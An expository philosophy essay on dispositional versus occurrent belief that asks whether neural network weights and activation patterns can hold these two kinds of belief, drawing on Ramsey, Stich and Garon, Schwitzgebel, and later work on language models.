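# Dispositional and occurrent belief, and whether neural network weights can hold dispositional beliefs

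## Beliefs, neural networks and the question between them

People keep their beliefs while they sleep. A woman who learned at school that kangaroos are marsupials still believes it when she is asleep and not thinking about kangaroos. Philosophers call this a dispositional belief, which a person has whether or not it is active, and contrast it with an occurrent belief, which is active at the moment.

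If a person still believes that kangaroos are marsupials while she sleeps, presumably something about her brain makes that so. Neural networks raise the same question, and they are easier to inspect than brains. A neural network is a computing system made of many simple connected units that loosely resemble nerve cells, and it gets its abilities from training. After training, a network may classify "Kangaroos are marsupials" as true every time someone presents the sentence, but it does nothing between sentences. What in the idle network, if anything, could be that belief?

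The natural place to look for the belief is in the network's trained connection strengths, and one proposal identifies it with a disposition that these strengths give the network. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990), the source of the kangaroo example, objects that such dispositions are too entangled with one another to be beliefs.

The dispute concerns people as much as machines, because the brain is also a network of connected cells. Connectionism, an approach in cognitive science, tries to explain human abilities with artificial neural networks. If connectionism is right about how the brain stores information, and nothing in such a network could be a belief, then the sleeping woman has no belief about kangaroos either.

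### Beliefs as attitudes to propositions

A proposition is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" mean the same thing, so they express the same proposition. A propositional attitude is a mental state directed at a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the examples of Ahmed, who hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, and Yifeng, who doubts that New York City will exist in four hundred years. Someone else might fear or believe the same proposition that Ahmed hopes is true. In the philosophers' sense, to believe a proposition is roughly to take it to be true. This requires no reflection, and most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that one has a head or that there is a mug on the desk.

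People ordinarily explain behavior by citing beliefs and desires. For example, someone might say that John went to the kitchen because he wanted a beer and believed there was one in the refrigerator. This practice is called folk psychology. Many philosophers regard it as a theory that posits beliefs and desires, among other things, which means it could turn out to be false. Ramsey and colleagues also assume it is a theory, while granting that others dispute this.

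Eliminativism is the thesis that beliefs and other propositional attitudes do not exist. Its defenders expect science to discard the concept of belief, as it discarded phlogiston, the substance chemists once invoked to explain burning. They must show more than that folk psychology contains mistakes, because people can be badly wrong about things that exist, as ancient astronomers were about the planets.

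### How a network computes

Each unit in a network carries a number, its activation, and each connection between units carries another number, its weight. A unit computes its activation from the units that feed into it. It multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of the connection, adds up the products, and adds one further number of its own, the bias. A positive weight therefore pushes the receiving unit's activation up, and a negative weight pushes it down. A squashing function then squeezes the total into a fixed range. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, begin with the sigmoid function, σ, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b:

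z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

activation = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Their worked example is a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. When the inputs are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the products of the weights and inputs are 0.10, 0.18 and 0.09. Adding these to the bias gives z = 0.87, which the sigmoid turns into an activation of 0.70. If the inputs change to 0, 0 and 1, the sum becomes 1.4 and the activation becomes 0.80, but the weights and the bias stay the same.

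Units are usually arranged in layers. The input units hold numbers that encode the question, the output units hold the answer, and the hidden units between them represent neither. Jurafsky and Martin show what a hidden layer contributes with a very small network that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The computer scientists Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot do this. The network does it easily with two hidden units. Its units use a simpler function than the sigmoid, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Both hidden units add up the two inputs, but the second has a bias of −1, so it stays at 0 unless both inputs are 1. The output unit subtracts twice the second hidden activation from the first.

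The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both produce hidden activations of 1 and 0, and the output is 1. For (1, 1), the hidden activations are 2 and 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0. The hidden layer has recoded the input so that one more unit can compute the answer.

An activation pattern is the set of values that a network's units take while it processes an input. The debate about belief focuses mostly on the hidden units' values, because these are the network's own recoding of the input.

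### How training sets the weights

In the two-input example, people chose the weights by hand. Nobody could do that for a network of any size, so researchers start with random weights and let a procedure correct them. The simplest version for present purposes is the delta rule, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives in this form:

change in weight = learning rate × (desired activation − actual activation) × incoming activation

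Suppose the three-input unit from the earlier example should have produced 1 instead of 0.70 for its first set of inputs, and the learning rate is 0.1. The error is 0.30, so the three weights rise by 0.015, 0.018 and 0.003. The bias, which counts as a weight on a constant input of 1, rises by 0.03. The unit now gives 0.71 for the same inputs. Training consists of many such small steps over many examples.

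The correction was for the first set of inputs only, but it also moved the unit's response to (0, 0, 1) from 0.80 to 0.81, because both responses depend on the same bias and share one weight. This shift is harmless, but on a larger scale, learning one association can damage others that the network had already learned, which researchers call catastrophic interference.

The delta rule requires a target activation for each unit it trains, and nobody has specified targets for the hidden units. Backpropagation instead calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to the total error at the output and adjusts the weights leading into that unit accordingly, working backwards layer by layer. The network's builder therefore never decides what the hidden units represent. Their representations are a by-product of training and can be hard to identify.

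### What lasts and what passes

Once training stops, the weights (which from here on include biases) stay the same whether the network is processing a sentence about dogs, a sentence about fish, or nothing. An activation pattern exists only while the network processes an input, and the next input replaces it. This difference is a little less sharp in some networks, where recurrent connections feed earlier activations back in, so that a trace of one word is still present when the next arrives. The trace is a kind of short-term memory, but it too consists of activations, and later ones replace it.

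So the weights, like the sleeping woman's belief, are there even when they aren't in use. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) wrote that researchers usually regard the weights as encoding a system's knowledge, and he compared them to a conventional computer's program. Neither description settles whether the weights include beliefs. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is also knowledge, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is hard to see how it could be a kind of belief unless cyclists have a great many beliefs about small details of balance and steering.

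### Where a system keeps a fact

Beliefs are easy to locate in older models of memory, some of which store sentences. For example, a robot might have in its memory a sentence in machine code that translates into English as "The chemical formula for water is H2O". When someone asks what water consists of, the robot retrieves that sentence and works out a reply from it. Philosophers who think that human minds work in a similar way speak metaphorically of sentences in a "belief box".

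The semantic network is another such model, familiar from the work of the psychologists Allan Collins and Ross Quillian around 1970. Each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved, so the node for "Cats have paws" links to the concepts of a cat and a paw. A question sets off activity that spreads along the links until it reaches an answer. Psychologists used such models to predict how quickly and accurately people answer questions from memory. Ramsey and colleagues emphasise that the propositions are separate from one another. A modeller can delete one and leave the rest untouched, and a search for an answer can end without reaching "Cats have paws". Despite its name, a semantic network differs greatly from the networks of the previous pages, because its designer writes in every node and label and gives each a meaning from the start.

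A localist neural network can come fairly close to this arrangement, because single units or small clusters stand for particular features of the world. If one unit stands for having feathers and another for laying eggs, a strong positive weight from the first to the second might count as representing the proposition that feathered things lay eggs. The hand-built network above is partly readable in the same way, since its second hidden unit is active only when both inputs are on.

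Trained networks are often much harder to interpret. NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in 1987, learned to pronounce written English. It came to distinguish vowels from consonants, but researchers found no single unit for either category. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, each category corresponded to a characteristic pattern of activity across all the hidden units.

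NETtalk represents vowels and consonants with spread-out activation, but for beliefs that outlast any activation, the relevant question is whether storage in the weights is spread out too. In distributed storage, each item is spread over many weights and each weight helps to store many items. Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network with distributed storage to judge sixteen statements such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". It had sixteen input units, four hidden units, one output unit and 73 weights in all. Their code for "Dogs have fur" switches on eight of the input units, and since an input of 0 contributes nothing, 41 of the 73 weights take part in judging it. Of those 41, 33 also take part in judging "Cats have fur". The fact about dogs can't be located in any four or five weights.

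An advantage of distributed storage is that damage to a few units or connections tends to make the network only somewhat less accurate overall, whereas losing one address in a sentence store would erase whatever sentence was there. The drawback is that it is no longer obvious where a given fact is stored.

### Language models

Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are very large networks of this general kind. A later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a language model as a network that takes in the words so far and returns a probability for each possible next word (strictly, for each token, which is a word or part of one). Training adjusts the weights so that the word that actually comes next gets a higher probability. A good model asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* will give a high probability to "Charles", and then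 to "Darwin". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and the largest models have many trillions. The main addition to the older design is attention, which lets the computation at one word draw on the activations at earlier words, in proportions that the network calculates afresh for each text. Engineers call these proportions "attention weights", an unfortunate name because they change with the input and so belong with the activations. The trained weights that the network uses to calculate them stay the same from one text to the next.

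## Dispositional, occurrent and tacit belief

"Salt dissolves in water" describes a disposition, and it is true even of salt in a dry cupboard. Similarly, a sleeping woman can believe that kangaroos are marsupials. "This salt is dissolving" describes an occurrence, an event at a particular time and place, and is true only while the salt is dissolving. Salt has the disposition only if there are conditions in which it would dissolve.

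Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, describes a disposition in general form: if condition C holds, object O will enter state S, or is likely to. C's coming to hold is the trigger, and O's entering S is the manifestation. When salt goes into water (the trigger), it dissolves (the manifestation). Some dispositions never manifest. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, notes that a vase can be fragile without ever breaking, whereas a person must have read the Bible several times to count as a Bible reader. At least some beliefs seem more like fragility, since a person can learn a fact and die before it comes to mind again.

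In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, but the thought rarely crosses his mind. He has the belief occurrently when it does, and only dispositionally the rest of the time. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, describe a dispositional belief as information that is available to the mind for endorsement, and an occurrent belief as a thought that someone is consciously endorsing. They point out that a normal adult has known that 7 + 5 = 12 without interruption since early childhood, but has consciously endorsed it only a handful of times.

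### A believer who stays silent

Until the early 1990s, a fairly standard analysis defined a disposition by a matching conditional. On this analysis, salt is soluble if and only if it would dissolve if someone put it in water. On a similar analysis of belief, Joe might count as believing there is beer in his fridge if and only if he would say so when asked.

But suppose Joe is stingy with his beer and won't admit to a thirsty guest that he has any, or, in Schwitzgebel's example, that Joe's speaking would set off a hair-trigger bomb. Joe stays silent when the guest asks, so the conditional is false, but he still believes there is beer in the fridge. Mark Johnston gave the standard physical parallel in 1992, a fragile glass packed so carefully that it survives a blow. The glass is still fragile, but the packing prevents its fragility from manifesting. Philosophers call such an obstacle a mask.

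Something in the believer's own mind can also mask a disposition. Kate has memorised the year of Queen Elizabeth's death for a history exam. When she reaches the question, the teacher announces that one minute is left, and her mind goes blank. Feeling that she can only guess, she writes "1603", which is right. Some philosophers have taken this to be a case of knowledge without belief. Rose and Schaffer reply that Kate lacks only the occurrent belief, and that her panic masks the disposition. She still has the date in memory from her studies, and presumably she did not write the correct one by accident.

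Rose and Schaffer also asked members of the public about Kate. In an earlier survey by Blake Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, 87% of respondents said that Kate knew the answer, but only 37% said that she believed it. Rose and Schaffer put both questions to the same people, and just over half said that she knew the answer but did not believe it. When they reworded the belief question to bring out the dispositional sense, people's answers then fit the view that knowledge requires belief. This is good evidence that people understand the dispositional sense when prompted, but it leaves open whether they usually mean this by "believe".

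The conditional also fails because of what philosophers call a fink, a device that gives an object a disposition, or takes it away, just when the trigger comes. In a 1994 paper, C. B. Martin imagined a dead electrical wire attached to a device that senses when a conductor touches the wire and instantly makes the wire live. It is true that current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, even though the wire is dead. If the device works in reverse, a live wire goes dead at the moment of contact, so the conditional is false even though the wire is live beforehand. A fink differs from a mask, which leaves the disposition in place and blocks its manifestation.

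Questions can work like Martin's device. If someone asks Joe whether 37 × 24 is 888, he will do the sum and say yes. He would have said yes if asked earlier, too, but he did not believe that the answer was 888 until the question made him work it out. Asking people what they believe therefore cannot by itself distinguish a belief they already had from one that the question produced.

One could perhaps rescue the conditional by adding "unless something interferes". Schwitzgebel thinks such a clause is unavoidable and not very embarrassing, because ordinary generalisations need it too. Traffic on Los Angeles freeways slows down at around five on weekdays, but not on holidays or after a freak snowstorm. He doubts that any rule could list in advance which interferences excuse a believer. A rough guide is how widely the person deviates from what the belief would lead us to expect. Without the bomb,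 Joe would talk and act like a man who believes there is beer in his fridge. But if he tells the guest that he has none, without lying, misunderstanding or yielding to any threat, he will probably deviate in many other ways, and the natural conclusion is that he does not realise the beer is there.

### Storage, or a pattern of dispositions

None of this settles what a dispositional belief is made of, and philosophers use the phrase for two rather different things.

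On the storage reading, a person dispositionally believes a proposition when her memory holds a representation with that content, ready for retrieval. The belief is the stored representation, and "dispositional" describes its readiness for use. The belief becomes occurrent when the representation becomes active, for instance by entering working memory, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science puts it. The simplest model is the robot with a sentence about water in its memory.

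On the dispositionalist reading, believing something is just having a pattern of dispositions. Gilbert Ryle wrote in 1949 that to believe the ice is dangerously thin is to be ready to tell oneself and others so and to object when someone denies it, but also to be prone to skate warily, shudder and dwell on possible disasters. Schwitzgebel calls the dispositions people are apt to associate with a belief its dispositional stereotype. For Joe's belief that there is beer in the fridge, the stereotype includes behavior (such as offering beer to a guest), conscious experience (such as surprise at finding the fridge empty) and inference (such as concluding that there is something in the fridge). The list is open-ended, and no single item is necessary or sufficient. A person has the belief if she matches enough of the stereotype in the respects that matter in the context.

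The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the two readings with an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who comes to Earth and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. He has the behavioral dispositions of a normal human, but nobody knows what is inside his head. For a dispositionalist, Rudolfo clearly believes that a field goal is worth three points, whereas on the storage reading, whether he believes it depends on what is inside his head. Philosophers still disagree about whether belief requires inner representations. *Against dispositionalism*, for example, defends a theory on which it does.

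Research on memory makes the storage reading hard to take literally. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, reviews evidence that memory alters information when taking it in, consolidating it and retrieving it. People tend to keep the gist and lose the rest. A leading question can add details to what they remember, and people who study a list of related words often wrongly remember that it included the theme word.

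Frise also questions whether memory stores endorsement. According to the research he reviews, memory does not record whether an item came from experience or imagination. People work this out at retrieval, through a process called source monitoring, from clues such as how detailed the item is. Someone who once imagined beer in the fridge may therefore have stored much the same thing as someone who saw it there, and nothing in storage marks only one of them as a belief. Frise concludes that if believing requires a special relation to a stored representation, people have no stored beliefs.

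That is probably too strong. Frise concedes that some well-memorised facts may survive unchanged, and the fact that kangaroos are marsupials might be one of them. A defender of storage could also say that memory keeps a trace from which the person reliably reconstructs the proposition, rather than a faithful copy. Frise replies that a trace with only the potential to produce a representation does not yet represent anything, and that anyone who counts the potential as enough has in effect become a dispositionalist. This reply seems right, but it is a reason to doubt that the two readings always differ much. It does not show that the sleeping woman has stopped believing anything about kangaroos.

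### Tacit beliefs and dispositions to believe

Most people believe that there are fewer than 47 planets in the solar system, although few have ever considered the matter. They also believe that there are fewer than 48, fewer than 49, and so on. If every belief needed its own stored representation, memory would have to hold an absurd number of representations about planets alone. Defenders of the storage reading usually answer that a person stores the belief that there are eight planets and holds the others tacitly, meaning without a separate stored representation for each.

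Some philosophers call tacit beliefs "dispositional", which can cause confusion. On the storage reading, the woman's belief about kangaroos is dispositional while she sleeps, but it is not tacit, because she learned it at school and has a representation of it in memory. The belief that there are fewer than 47 planets is tacit until someone consciously judges that this is so, because a representation with that content is then present.

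Daniel Dennett suggested that a person tacitly believes whatever she could swiftly derive from what she explicitly believes. This accounts for the example of the planets, and for the belief that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States, an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. But swiftness comes in degrees, so there is no sharp line between what people tacitly believe and what they could merely work out. If Joe takes ten seconds to multiply 37 by 24 in his head, it is unclear whether he already believed the answer, or whether he would have if he could do it in half a second.

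Dennett also described a case that derivation cannot cover. A chess program has many features, including specific strategies, that together make it almost always try to get its queen out early. No part of the program represents an instruction to do this, and the instruction does not follow swiftly from anything the program does represent. Few philosophers would say that the program literally has beliefs, but something similar could presumably happen in a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this is awkward for defenders of representations. If they deny that the person has the belief, they ignore a pattern of behavior that looks just like belief, but if they grant it, they make the pattern sufficient for belief whatever representations lie underneath, which is close to what dispositionalists have maintained.

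Robert Audi drew a further distinction in his 1994 paper *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe*. A person with a dispositional belief already holds it and recalls it when it comes to mind, whereas a person with a mere disposition to believe is ready to form a belief she does not yet hold.

Two of Alvin Goldman's examples, both of which Frise discusses, illustrate Audi's distinction. Ichabod formed a belief years ago on excellent evidence. He has forgotten the evidence, but he affirms the belief without hesitation whenever he thinks of it. While he is thinking about something else, his belief is dispositional. In the other example, a train passenger has just woken from a nap and has not opened his eyes. As soon as he does, he will believe that there is, say, a red barn beside the track. Until then, he has a disposition to believe this but does not believe it. Opening his eyes,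 like touching Martin's wire, produces the state that it might seem to test for.

It is harder to say in general what separates the two men. Some dispositionalists exclude dispositions that depend on new information from the senses. That takes care of the passenger but not of Joe and his multiplication, which needs no new information. Frise's own proposal, meant as a substitute for stored belief in case there is none, does better. A person has the substitute for a given proposition when:

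1. she is disposed to believe it;
2. she is disposed to believe that she believed it before;
3. she is not disposed to believe that her most recent attitude to it was something other than belief.

Ichabod passes the test. The passenger and Joe fail, because the passenger would not suppose that he had believed in the barn all along, and Joe would not suppose that he had always believed 37 × 24 to be 888. The case of the 47 planets is close to belief, since most people would insist that they already believed it. One weakness of the test is that it relies on people's impressions of their own past beliefs, which could be wrong. Someone might feel that she had always believed something she has just worked out.

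Audi's distinction also allows a stricter view of the planets example. If a person has never considered whether there are fewer than 47 planets, one could say that she has only a disposition to form that belief and forms it the first time someone asks. This view is attractive on the storage reading because it lets each belief correspond to a stored representation. It is less natural for a dispositionalist, since someone who would be astonished to hear of a forty-seventh planet, and who would dismiss a book that listed fifty, already has much of the pattern of dispositions that makes up the belief.

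### What makes a belief occurrent

David Hume, in the *Treatise* of 1739–40, defined belief as "a lively idea related to or associated with a present impression". For Hume, an impression is a perception or feeling, and an idea is its fainter copy in thought. Marušić (2020) notes in *Does Hume Hold a Dispositional Account of Belief?* that the *Treatise* seems to contain a classic example of a theory on which beliefs are occurrences. If belief is a lively idea, it should last only as long as the idea is lively, so the sleeping woman would believe nothing about kangaroos.

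This eighteenth-century view has a modern version, which Palermos considers under the name epistemic presentism, on which there are no dispositional beliefs and people believe only what they are thinking now. It is motivated by a worry about notebooks and phones. If information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, and a phone can play the same role as memory, then people would seem to believe what is on their phones before looking it up. Denying that there are dispositional beliefs avoids this result, but it has a serious drawback, because explanations of behavior constantly rely on beliefs that people don't have in mind at the time. A driver stops at a red light because she believes that red means stop, even if she isn't thinking about it.

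The driver also raises the question of what "occurrent" means, because she is not conscious of her belief about red lights, yet it still affects how she drives. Bartlett (2018), in *Occurrent states*, finds that philosophers usually presuppose one of two accounts and rarely spell either out. One account equates occurrent states with conscious states. The other treats non-occurrent states as dispositions and occurrent states as their manifestations. Bartlett rejects both and proposes that occurrent states are active states.

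Frise, who also uses "occurrent" to mean active, gives an example of a belief that is active but not conscious. A man realises that he needs food for a party, pictures a particular shop and sets off for it. His belief that the shop sells food helped to send him there, although he never consciously thought it. This belief is not occurrent on the first of the accounts that Bartlett rejects, but it presumably is on Bartlett's own. Kate's case is similar. Rose and Schaffer say that she lacks the occurrent belief that Elizabeth died in 1603 because she cannot consciously endorse it, but they also suspect that her memory is guiding what she writes. If so, her belief is active, and therefore occurrent in Bartlett's sense, despite her panic.

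Activity is the more useful criterion for explaining behavior, and it does not require first deciding what is conscious. But "active" still needs a definition. A state might count as active because something is happening within it or because it is currently affecting other states, and perhaps a belief could meet one condition without the other. The category of occurrent states is also in doubt, because an occurrence unfolds over time while a state simply obtains. Steward (2018), in a chapter also titled *Occurrent States*, argues that explaining how anything occurrent could be a state is harder than some philosophers suppose.

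### Judgment without belief

According to dispositionalists, to believe that plaid ties are hideous is to have a certain pattern of dispositions. Harry's passing thought that they are hideous is then not a belief, because a thought is an event rather than a disposition. It can only manifest the belief, as dissolving manifests solubility. Schwitzgebel accepts this consequence and concludes that there are no occurrent beliefs, only judgments.

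English grammar gives some support to the view that believing is not an occurrence. We can say that Corina runs and that she is running, but not that Armando "is believing" that New York may not exist in 200 years. More importantly, Corina stops running at the end of her workout, but Armando does not stop believing when he turns to something else. A philosopher could stipulate that "occurrent belief" means judgment, but Schwitzgebel objects that the phrase suggests that anyone who makes the judgment has the belief. Similarly, nobody calls a breakage "occurrent fragility", because things that are not fragile also break.

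Schwitzgebel's main example is a philosophy professor called Juliet. She has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and sincerely judges that all races are equally intelligent. She argues for this view with conviction. Yet on the first day of class the Black students never look bright to her. When one of them makes an insightful comment, she is more surprised than she would be if a non-Black student had made it, and the bias affects her grading. She may know this about herself and want to change it.

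Philosophers disagree about what Juliet believes. Aaron Zimmerman would say that she believes in equality, since she is not ignorant of the truth and needs no further argument. Tamar Gendler would agree, and would attribute her contrary behavior to an "alief", a habitual and automatic response that does not follow the evidence as beliefs do. David Hunter would say that she has the racist belief but wishes she did not. Another view is that she switches between the two beliefs. Schwitzgebel asks what she would then believe while mowing the lawn and thinking about neither.

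Schwitzgebel himself thinks Juliet is in between believing in equality and not believing in it. He compares her to a computer that is stable except after a print job. It is right to tell someone who wants to play games on a plane that the computer is stable, and to tell someone who needs to print a dissertation that it isn't. The full answer lists the conditions under which it is stable. Likewise, anyone predicting what Juliet will say in a debate can say that she believes in equality, and a student she has graded unfairly can say that she doesn't. Schwitzgebel argues, against Gendler, that habits respond to evidence too, if sometimes slowly. For example, people who start parking in a different lot soon set off in the right direction without thinking.

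Under Rose and Schaffer's definition, however, Juliet does believe that the races are equally intelligent. They hold that anyone who consciously endorses a proposition thereby has the dispositional belief, since she could hardly endorse information that was not available to her. Juliet's case therefore cannot refute the view that judgment guarantees belief, because anyone who defines dispositional belief as available information will already count her as a believer. Schwitzgebel acknowledges this and presents his argument as a practical one. He argues that if the concept of belief covers how people live as well as what they sincerely say, they will find it harder to assume that their behavior matches their convictions. A drawback is that he has to say Juliet knows the races are equally intelligent without quite believing it.

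A person can also judge that something is true without acquiring a lasting disposition to match. For example, someone at a party introduces himself as Jerry, and a minute later the other guest has forgotten his name. She judged that he was called Jerry as she shook his hand. Whether she also had the dispositions of someone who believes it depends, in Schwitzgebel's view, on what one holds fixed. She would have got the name right if asked in the hotel lobby while it was still echoing in her head, but not if her mind had first gone back to its normal state.

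## Matching the two kinds of belief to weights and activation patterns

Critics of Ramsey and colleagues suggested that a trained network's lasting weights correspond to a person's lasting beliefs, and its temporary activation patterns to a person's temporary judgments. Ramsey and colleagues reported this suggestion in their 1990 paper in order to answer it. The critics thought that a network might hold its beliefs separately after all, in a way that nobody would notice from a list of its weights.

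### Beliefs as activation patterns

Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins, among others, suggested that a belief is a pattern of activation across the hidden units. Network A, the small network that judges sixteen statements about animals, has four hidden units, so each pattern is a list of four numbers. "Dogs have fur" produces (21, 75, 73, 12), presumably as percentages of full activation. These numbers can serve as coordinates in a four-dimensional space, where each statement has its own point.

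Ramsey and colleagues gave two reasons against identifying beliefs with activation patterns. First, beliefs last, but a network has the pattern for a statement only while that statement is its input. Second, people have an enormous number of beliefs at once, but a network has at most one activation pattern at a time.

The argument from number is the weaker of the two, because a brain is not one small network. O'Brien and Opie's *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience* (1999) describes the mind as a coalition of many special-purpose networks, each of which could have its own pattern. But nobody supposes that the brain keeps a pattern active for every fact a person learned at school. The argument from duration seems decisive. Neurons fire at random rates during dreamless sleep, and on O'Brien and Opie's account they don't settle into any stable pattern that could be the sleeping woman's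 belief about kangaroos.

Both reasons apply only to dispositional beliefs. An occurrent belief does not have to last, and people have only a few at a time, so an activation pattern could still be an occurrent belief.

### Beliefs as dispositions to produce patterns

Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested something like the obvious repair, which is to treat network A's long-standing belief that dogs have fur as its disposition to arrive at the activation pattern (21, 75, 73, 12) when someone presents the statement. The network has this disposition whatever its units are doing at the moment, just as a dry sugar cube is still soluble. Some people went further and proposed that a network's dispositional beliefs are these dispositions and its occurrent beliefs are the activation patterns.

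This answers both earlier objections. The disposition lasts as long as the weights do, and a network can have many dispositions at once, just as a sugar cube is both soluble and brittle. Ramsey and colleagues accept that the dispositions endure, but deny that they are separate enough to be beliefs.

The proposal can be stated more exactly. Let W be the network's weights and x_p the input that encodes the proposition p. Call the resulting hidden pattern h_W(x_p) and the resulting output y_W(x_p). Then:

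the network believes p if and only if h_W(x_p) is in the region R_p and y_W(x_p) > 0.9

R_p is a small region of the hidden space around the point for p. It is a region rather than an exact point because a little more training will usually move the point slightly, and that shift shouldn't end the belief. The figure of 0.9 comes from Ramsey and colleagues, who stopped training when the network's output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one.

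The condition on the hidden units specifies which proposition the network is processing, and the condition on the output specifies its verdict. If the output unit uses the sigmoid function, its activation exceeds 0.9 exactly when its weighted sum exceeds the natural logarithm of 9, which is about 2.2. With hidden activations h₁ to h₄, output weights v₁ to v₄ and bias b, the verdict is "true" when:

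v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + v₃h₃ + v₄h₄ + b > 2.2

This inequality divides the hidden space in two with a flat boundary. "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills" correspond to different points, both on the "true" side.

The weights, the disposition and the activation pattern are distinct. The weights are the causal base of the disposition, as a sugar cube's molecular structure is the causal base of its solubility. The activation pattern manifests the disposition.

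If the weights themselves were the belief, Network A would have only one belief, because it has only one set of weights. Different weights can also ground the same disposition. The network gives exactly the same outputs for all 24 possible orders of its four hidden units, as long as each unit's connections move with it. Reordering the units might change the pattern for "Dogs have fur" to (75, 21, 73, 12), so R_p has to be specified separately for each network.

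A pattern can also occur without the disposition. A researcher could scramble the weights between the input and the hidden units and then set the hidden units to (21, 75, 73, 12) by hand. The network would still output "true", but it would probably no longer do so when given the statement as input.

### How the match developed

Smolensky's 1988 paper already contained both halves of the match, though he wrote about knowledge and consciousness rather than belief. He located a network's knowledge in its weights and proposed that people are conscious only of activity patterns that extend over large regions of the network and stay stable for a relatively long time.

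Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, applied the same division to belief. She suggested that a network's learning history and connection strengths may explain its standing beliefs, while the current pattern in its hidden units may explain its occurrent ones. She added this point only briefly, and her main case against the 1990 argument concerns how beliefs have to be realised.

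Egan sees no reason to demand a single account of both kinds of belief. She points out that theories on which the mind manipulates sentences don't have one either, since they treat beliefs without a stored sentence as dispositions. According to Egan, defenders of these theories have not explained how such a disposition could come to play a part in a mental process. This is a fair reply for the belief that there are fewer than 47 planets, but it is less convincing for the belief about kangaroos, because the mind could store that one as a sentence and retrieve it.

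O'Brien and Opie reached a similar division by adapting Daniel Dennett's classification of ways to represent information. A system represents something explicitly if it has a distinct physical object for it, such as a symbol on a tape. Information is potentially explicit if the system has no such object for it but can produce one. Dennett also used the word "tacit", but for know-how built into a system's basic operations. O'Brien and Opie argue that a network's stable activation patterns are explicit and that its weights hold everything that is potentially explicit. They quote the philosopher Dan Lloyd, who had described the unconscious part of the mind as "dispositional capacities latent in the weights".

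A conventional computer cannot use a potentially explicit conclusion until it has written it down, but in a neural network the weights that store information also do the processing. O'Brien and Opie infer that stored information can have effects without first becoming explicit, and that all of it is, in a real sense, active whenever the network responds. This makes it harder to define an occurrent belief as an active one. If every stored belief is active in every response, the occurrent beliefs must be those the network has made explicit in an activation pattern.

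O'Brien and Opie's main thesis is the much bolder claim that conscious experience consists of stable activation patterns in the brain. Schröder (1999), in *What has consciousness to do with explicit representations and stable activation vectors?*, objects that whether a representation is explicit depends on how the system processes it as well as on its structure. If so, to know what a network is occurrently representing, one has to know both its activation pattern and what the rest of the system does with that pattern.

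O'Brien and Opie also deny that a network simulated on a digital computer has real activation patterns, since a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane. They may be right about experience, but a simulated network gives the same answers as the network it simulates, and this seems to matter more for belief.

Chalmers (2025) states the match most plainly for current AI systems, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He says in passing, without arguing for it, that a neural network would encode occurrent attitudes in its activations and dispositional ones in its weights. Like Schwitzgebel, he thinks "judgment" may be a better name for an occurrent belief. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in a preprint of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, make the same distinction for language models, but they write of dispositional and occurrent representations.

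Chalmers wants researchers to build "thought logging" systems that would list an AI system's propositional attitudes as they change. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning and then a judgment, with 80% confidence, that a certain move will win. But a system that believes p arguably also has the dispositional belief that p or q, for every q, so a complete log would need infinitely many entries. One of his solutions is to record only occurrent attitudes.

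Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, describes how a language model's weights might hold a dispositional belief. Suppose a model is completing "Michael Jordan plays". In Beckmann's idealised account, attention first carries information about "Michael" to the place where the model is processing "Jordan". One set of weights detects the combination and activates a feature (a direction in the space of activations) for Michael Jordan. A second set responds by activating other features, such as "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". The association between Jordan and basketball is in the weights even when the model is processing something else. Beckmann suggests that such associations are dispositional beliefs and that active features are occurrent ones, but leaves the details for later work.

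Beckmann's proposal differs slightly from the one Ramsey and colleagues discussed. For Beckmann, the dispositional belief is an association in the weights, which is closer to the storage reading of dispositional belief. On Block and Jackson's suggestion, the belief is the disposition to respond in a certain way, whatever arrangement of weights is responsible. A model might be disposed to judge that Jordan played basketball because of one direct association, or because it can quickly reach that judgment from several others. The difference would matter only on Beckmann's version.

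### Entertaining a false proposition

Six of the sixteen statements that Network A learned to judge are false, including "Cats have gills" and "Fish have fleas". Each false statement produces a hidden pattern, as the true ones do. If believing p just meant being disposed to produce the pattern for p, the network would believe that fish have fleas, and every other statement it can process. But a person can read and understand "Fish have fleas", and so entertain the thought, without believing it.

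Chalmers makes the related point that knowing which proposition an AI system represents does not tell us its attitude to that proposition. A person might suppose that it is raining, for example, to work out whether rain would cancel a match. *Are language models rational?*, a 2024 paper on coherence and belief revision, notes that even minds with beliefs have representational states that are not beliefs. Belief differs from these other states because its standard of correctness is truth, so a false belief is defective in a way that a false supposition need not be.

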